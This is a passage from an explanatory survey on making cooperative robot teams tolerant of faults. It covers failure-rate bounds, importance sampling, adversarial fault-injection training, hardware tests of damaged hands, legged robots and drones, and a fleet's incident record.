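Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents that harvest apples from trees, which stop producing if the agents take every apple. Some agents had trained by reinforcement learning and others used the language model GPT-4. Scores generally fell as more apples vanished, but the trained agents scored higher after three small losses than after two, which the researchers attribute to the reward for improvement. In a second experiment, two greedy bots joined the harvest for a while, much as a malfunctioning robot might disrupt a team. The language-model agents scored higher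 in this experiment, although the trained agents had generally coped better with vanishing apples. Each curve comes from only five runs, so the measure is better established as a definition than as a way to rank agents.

### From test results to a failure rate

An operator usually wants to know how often the team will fail. This requires a definition, such as "fewer than four parcels delivered", and trials that chance selects from the conditions of actual use. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence:

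$$p\;\le\;1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a team completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. Engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent. A single failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6 per cent.

The trials have to be independent. Suppose the engineers run 30 trials on each of ten floor plans, and whether the team fails depends only on the plan. They then have ten independent trials instead of 300, and the bound is 26 per cent.

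The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. Suppose the team always fails on wet floors and never on dry ones, and the floor is wet in 0.5 per cent of trials. There is a 22 per cent chance that none of the 300 trials has a wet floor, in which case the team passes them all. The bound of 1 per cent is still correct, because the true failure rate across this mixture is 0.5 per cent. But if the floor is wet one day in five in winter, the team will fail on 20 per cent of winter days.

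Combinations of faults are hard to test at random because they are rare. If each of four robots fails during a mission with probability 0.02, independently of the others, the chance that two or more fail is

$$1-0.98^4-4\times0.02\times0.98^3\approx0.0023,$$

or 0.23 per cent. Engineers would need about 128,000 random missions to see 300 of these. It is quicker to simulate a few hundred missions for each number of failed robots, choose the details at random, and weight the results by how often each case occurs.

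Independence between robots is a risky assumption here as well. Suppose that in 1 per cent of missions a shared cause, such as a bad software update or spilled oil, disables several robots at once. The chance of losing two or more rises to $0.01+0.99\times0.0023$, or about 1.2 per cent, five times as high. The last column of this table contains invented test results:

| Robots that fail | Share of missions if failures are independent | Share with a 1 per cent shared cause | Missions that fail in this case |
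|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% |
| One | 7.5% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Two or more | 0.23% | 1.2% | 60% |

Weighting the last column by the shares gives an overall failure rate of 0.6 per cent with independent failures and 1.2 per cent with the shared cause. The team is the same in both cases, so an engineer who tested its policies without studying how robots fail together could misjudge the failure rate by a factor of two.

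### Why adversarial trials can't count as random ones

An adversary selects conditions because they cause harm, so the share of its trials that end in failure is a poor guide to how often the team will fail. In the warehouse, 6 of the 2,400 ways for one motor to die are disastrous. If every way is equally likely, random trials with one dead motor end in disaster 0.25 per cent of the time. An adversary that has found those six can cause a disaster in all 300 of its trials, while one that has learned only to block the dock may cause none. For zero disasters in 300 trials, the formula for random trials would give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the disaster rate, but the adversary may have tested the same harmless fault every time.

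Engineers can correct for the selection with a method called importance sampling if they know how likely each condition was in the test and how likely it is in use. Suppose a test program picks one of the six disastrous failures half the time and one of the others the rest of the time, with equal chances within each group. Each disastrous failure comes up in one trial in 12 instead of one in 2,400, so each resulting disaster should count as 0.005 of a disaster. With 150 disasters in 300 trials, the estimate is $150\times0.005/300$, which is again 0.25 per cent.

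The correction works only if the test can produce every harmful condition that occurs in use. If a learned adversary always blocks the dock, the test never includes a blocked aisle, and weighting the trials cannot account for the failures a blocked aisle would cause. Engineers can still use the failures the adversary finds to repair the team. They then need fresh random trials to estimate the repaired team's failure rate, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

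## Do the results carry over to physical robots?

Random trials in a simulator measure how often a team fails in that simulator. The same rate is more likely to hold in a warehouse if the simulated robots, floor and faults closely resemble the real ones. The least realistic experiments use grid worlds and video games, where a robot is little more than a marker that moves from square to square. Physics simulation adds mass, friction and motors. On hardware, researchers can make a working part act broken, for instance by sending a motor no power. The most realistic tests physically remove or alter a part, which can have side effects that nobody programmed.

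*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey, grades work on a different scale, which runs from simulation through laboratories to varied real-world settings. A robot can reach the top of that scale without any part failing, so a high grade is weak evidence that it can handle faults.

Few studies of robot teams go beyond simulation. The experiments with ARTS, RADAR, MARTA and ROMANCE used grids, simple simulated worlds and StarCraft battles. Most of the evidence on faults in real hardware comes from single machines.

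### A robot hand with damaged joints

In *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a three-fingered robot hand called D'Claw to turn a valve 180 degrees with any one or two of its nine joints damaged. A damaged joint stays at a random angle, ignores commands and always reports a position of zero.

Between rounds of training, the program looks for damage that the current policy handles badly. It breaks each of the nine joints in turn, keeps the most harmful failure, and then tries each of the other eight joints as a second failure. This takes 17 tests, compared with 36 for every possible pair, but it can miss a disastrous pair if neither failure is harmful on its own. The adversary is a fixed search procedure that learns nothing, which suits a decision the program makes only once per round.

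The policy receives a list of the broken joints, and training did not converge without it. A real robot would therefore need a reliable way to detect which of its joints are broken.

Yang and colleagues moved their damage-trained policy from the simulator to a real hand without further training and tested it ten times on each pair of damaged joints. It handled most pairs, with success rates similar to those in simulation, while a policy trained only on a healthy hand mostly failed. When they also added random noise to the commands, the damage-trained policy succeeded in 23 of 30 runs and the healthy-hand policy in 3.

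The ordinary policy is a weak baseline, though. In an earlier test it could not turn the real valve even with every joint working, so part of its failure came from the move to hardware. The damage-trained policy also did better in simulation, so the damage training itself probably helped. But the hardware tests didn't include a policy trained on randomly chosen damage, so they can't show that searching for difficult cases made a difference. Each pair was also run only ten times, and even ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

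The same study trained a four-legged robot, D'Kitty, in simulation only. Its task was harder than the hand's because a hand can stop using a damaged finger, but a walking robot still needs its damaged leg for balance.

### Walking with a dead motor

More recent work has tested damaged walking robots on real ground. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) uses Kyon, a 68-kilogram robot with four legs and 12 joints. Heavy robots have less spare motor power than small ones and can't recover by taking many quick steps, so the policy also controls how fast the robot steps.

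In each training run, one random joint weakens at a random moment and stays weak until the end. A faulty joint starts with 25 per cent of its normal strength. Each time the robot copes well, the program lowers that joint's faulty strength by 1.25 percentage points, so the motor goes completely dead after 20 good runs. This gradual increase in difficulty is close to the opposite of what an adversary would do, which is to go straight to the worst fault.

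Unlike the hand, Kyon doesn't receive a list of broken joints. During training, the critic's input includes which joint has failed, and the policy learns to infer this from its last three sets of sensor readings. Most of the benefit came from adding one earlier set. With two sets, the policy can estimate how fast each joint is moving, which it doesn't receive directly, and that may be enough to detect a limp leg.

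Gravina and colleagues tested each trained policy on 1,024 simulated robots on stepped terrain and found knee failures the hardest to handle. After a knee failure, the robot often switched to walking on three legs. On the real Kyon, they used software to cut power to the rear-left knee, and the robot kept walking across flat ground. They don't report how many hardware trials they ran or how often the robot succeeded, so the result shows only that the policy can work on a real robot.

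The two studies also simulate opposite faults. The hand's damaged joints are rigid, while Kyon's failed knee swings freely. An adversary that subtracts from motor commands can reproduce the failed knee. Only a very strong one can reproduce a jammed gearbox, because a jammed joint resists whatever load the rest of the robot puts on it. To cover both faults, engineers have to change the simulated joint itself.

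*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) tests walking robots in simulation and on hardware with a failed front leg, a failed hind leg, and the failure of both hind legs, which leaves the robot dragging its body. In *FT-WBC* (2026), a simulated walking robot with an arm shifts its posture after a joint failure so that the arm keeps its reach.

### Wind, blows and the wrong propellers

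Disturbances are easier to create on hardware than faults are. *RAPTOR* (2025) presents a single policy that can fly many different quadrotors. The policy learned by imitating other policies rather than by facing an adversary. One quadrotor flew outdoors in wind of about 7 metres per second with gusts up to 10. The researchers also hit flying quadrotors with a tool and rested the tool on top of one. In one of the few tests with a physically altered part, another quadrotor flew with four mismatched propellers, although training had never included unequal ones.

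*WAND* (2026) adds a wind estimator to a quadrotor's navigation policy and tests it indoors with fans. The paper leaves wind that varies from place to place for future work. Drone teams can't avoid such wind, because each drone pushes air down onto whatever flies below it.

Engineers may not need a very realistic wind model to train drones to handle wind. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) trained policies on five wind models, from still air to a detailed simulation of the lower atmosphere, and tested every policy in every kind of wind. For a hovering racing drone, the policy trained on simple gusts ranked first in all the tests, and the ranking held for a 27-gram drone. The force the drone had available to correct its position limited its robustness. A learned adversary that produces only simple gusts could therefore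 be adequate, at least for one drone. Huang also found that a conventional controller, tuned once, never crashed, so a learned policy isn't the only option.

### Teams on hardware

Trained teams can transfer well to physical robots when there are no faults. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) compares the same policies in simulation and on real ground robots. In a transport task, teams trained with each of four algorithms succeeded every time in simulation. On the real robots, three of the teams still succeeded every time, and the fourth succeeded 80 per cent of the time. In a second task, the real scores were within about 6 per cent of the simulated ones. But the paper warns that an accurate simulation of one robot doesn't guarantee an accurate simulation of several, because the outcome depends on how they interact.

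Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest hardware test of a misbehaving team member in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*. Ten small wheeled robots started at random positions and had to gather in one place. The team had learned the task in simulation by ordinary MARL. The researchers froze the team's policies and gave control of one robot to an adversary, also trained in simulation. They tested five kinds of adversary, each in ten runs on the real robots.

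With four of them, the other nine robots gathered as usual while the adversary drove away. With the fifth, one of the nine followed the adversary and gathered with it instead. So one misbehaving robot can mislead a trained teammate on real hardware, although Li and colleagues don't report how many of the ten runs this happened in.

The other four results are at least as informative about accidental failures. Those adversaries had also learned to do harm, but they didn't visibly disturb the rest of the team. A robot that drives off because of a software fault would probably do no more damage than they did. But a missing robot does little harm in a gathering task because the space it leaves blocks nobody. In a narrow aisle, a robot could do harm by blocking the others, without misleading them.

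The swarm trial of MIR3 used the same task and the same model of robot. It is the closest thing to hardware evidence that preparing for hostile teammates helps a team, though MIR3 trains without an adversary. The ordinary MADDPG team failed in that trial after coping in simulation, so a simulated test alone would not have revealed the problem.

Drones are a harder test, because a drone that fails can't just stop. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a team of real drones carries a load on cables and controls the load's position and tilt. The team kept working after the complete loss of one drone in flight. Each drone observes the load and receives no messages from the others, so it may detect the loss of a teammate just from the load sagging. The paper attributes the transfer from simulation to a robust low-level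 controller, among other design choices.

Spare thrust matters as well as the policy. If four drones share a load equally and one drops out, each of the others must carry a third of the load instead of a quarter, or 33 per cent more. A drone that was already using 80 per cent of its lifting capacity for its share can't do that, however well its policy was trained.

*Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both fault tests and hardware flights, but as separate experiments. The fault tests, apparently run in simulation, covered lost messages and noisy distance sensors for teams of five, with 100 episodes per condition. In the hardware flights, small drones carried loads in ten scenarios with an average position error below 5.8 centimetres. A central computer estimated the drones' positions and gave each policy its own share of the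 information. The flights therefore tested the policies with real motors and air, but not with separate sensors and radios on each drone, where many team faults start.

Simulated studies suggest that a team needs some training for losing a member, though perhaps not training against an adversary. In a predator-prey task in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an ordinary team's completion rate fell from 87 to 38 per cent when one agent failed at the fifth step. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), training in teams of varying size was enough for drones to keep working after losing members mid-run, and more failures in training brought no consistent further benefit. This makes sense if a failed drone simply disappears, because the remaining drones form a smaller team of a size already included in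 training.

| How real the test is | Single machines | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds and video games | Rare in work on robot faults | ARTS, RADAR, MARTA, ROMANCE and most other methods |
| Physics simulation | RARL and many successors; the floating platform of Castan and Olivarez-Mendez | Pooled robot arms, quadrotor swarms |
| Hardware with healthy parts made to act broken | Hand of Yang and colleagues; walking robot of Gravina and colleagues | Two trials with ten wheeled robots, some under an adversary's control |
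| Hardware with a part altered or lost | Quadrotor with mismatched propellers | Drones that carry a load after losing a teammate |

### What fails in a real fleet

Researchers choose which faults a robot must withstand in hardware tests, and a maintenance record can show them which faults actually occur. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) documents one working day of 96 two-armed robots that practised packing phones into boxes. Excluding an hour's lunch break, they ran for almost seven hours, or 660 robot-hours.

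The record lists 30 incidents on 22 robots:

- Nineteen began with a computing or network fault, such as a server running out of memory. They affected 18 robots and lasted a median of 15 minutes.
- Nine began with a hardware fault in the chassis, joints, battery or sensors. They affected six robots and lasted a median of 8 minutes, but one took 72.
- In the other two, the robot wasn't ready, for example because it was switched off.

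At 11:24, robot 20 lost the link to the inertial sensor in its base. It was back at work at 11:37, after an 11-minute restart. The rest of the fleet could keep working in the meantime because each robot had its own station. If robot 20 had been holding one end of a heavy crate, its partner would have had to wait 13 minutes or find another way to move it.

These faults look quite different from most of those in training. Joint damage, the subject of both single-robot studies above, can account for at most 9 of the 30 incidents. The durations also differ. At one decision per second, a 15-minute fault lasts 900 steps, longer than an entire 600-step warehouse run, while MARTA's faults are usually far shorter. Faults in ARTS and RADAR last the whole run, which is closer, but their teams never practise with a robot that returns to work after a fault.

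The faults were also clustered. Robots 44 to 47 stopped within two minutes of one another when host memory ran out, and none returned before the run ended. The record counts incidents that began within two minutes of each other as one event, which reduces the 30 incidents to 19 events. If the incidents had been independent, there would have been about 26. An adversary allowed to break only one robot at a time would never produce the loss of four neighbours together.

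On average, a robot had one incident every 22 hours, so a team of four with the same rate would have one every five and a half hours. Incidents took up 1.3 per cent of robot time. If the four robots failed independently, at least one would be out of action about 5 per cent of the time. An engineer could use figures like these to decide how often training runs should include a fault.

The numbers come from one site on one day, with operators standing by. The policy also ran on remote servers, so a network fault stopped a robot that might have kept going with an onboard computer. Warehouse robots would have a different mix of failures, probably with more worn wheels and flat batteries.

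### Which differences can an adversary represent?

Some differences between the simulator and the warehouse, such as delay, are easy to put under an adversary's control. In the fleet, 83 per cent of the operations that returned actions to the robots took between 200 and 250 milliseconds, including any time spent waiting or computing. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers up to 25 centimetres in that time, so the robot in the earlier braking example would need 0.85 metres of free floor instead of 0.6. If the simulator stores recent commands, the adversary can choose how late each one arrives. Gravina and colleagues took a more direct approach and ran their simulator with the real robot's communication software before the hardware test. The policy coped with the timing differences without having trained on them.

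Shared networks are almost as easy. Engineers can let the adversary disable a server or a radio access point instead of a robot, and the simulator computes which robots lose their connection. This requires a list of what each robot depends on, which the operator should already have. The fault budget has to include servers as well as robots.

Robots also differ slightly from one another, and in the 96-robot run, some succeeded in most of their attempts while others failed in most of theirs. An adversary can simulate such differences by giving each robot its own fixed error, much as researchers did with the simulated arms in 2020.

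The simulator needs some changes before it can model low batteries. Many simulators give motors the same strength throughout a run, and a ten-minute training run is too short to drain a full battery. Once the simulator tracks charge and weakens the motors as the charge falls, the adversary can start robot 3 with a nearly empty battery. It can also start all four robots with low batteries, as might happen if they left their chargers at the same time.

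To model failed robots as obstacles, a simulator must keep them in the scene. StarCraft removes destroyed units from the battlefield, and a simulation that only removes a failed drone from the team can't model it falling on someone. If the simulator leaves a failed robot in an aisle, an adversary can learn where stopping a robot does the most damage.

Contact between robots is the hardest thing to simulate accurately. When robot 1 drives into a stopped robot 3, it may push robot 3 aside, jam against it or tip over its own load. An adversary can choose the friction and the moment of impact, but the simulator's contact model determines which of these happens. If that model is wrong, training makes things worse, because the adversary learns to exploit errors in the simulator as well as real weaknesses in the team. For example, if two simulated robots that overlap slightly spring apart at high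 speed, the adversary will learn to cause overlaps, and the team will learn to keep a distance that real robots don't need. Engineers can watch recordings of the adversary's most successful runs and repeat a few of the collisions with two real robots at low speed. If the real robots behave differently, they should correct the contact model before training the team further.
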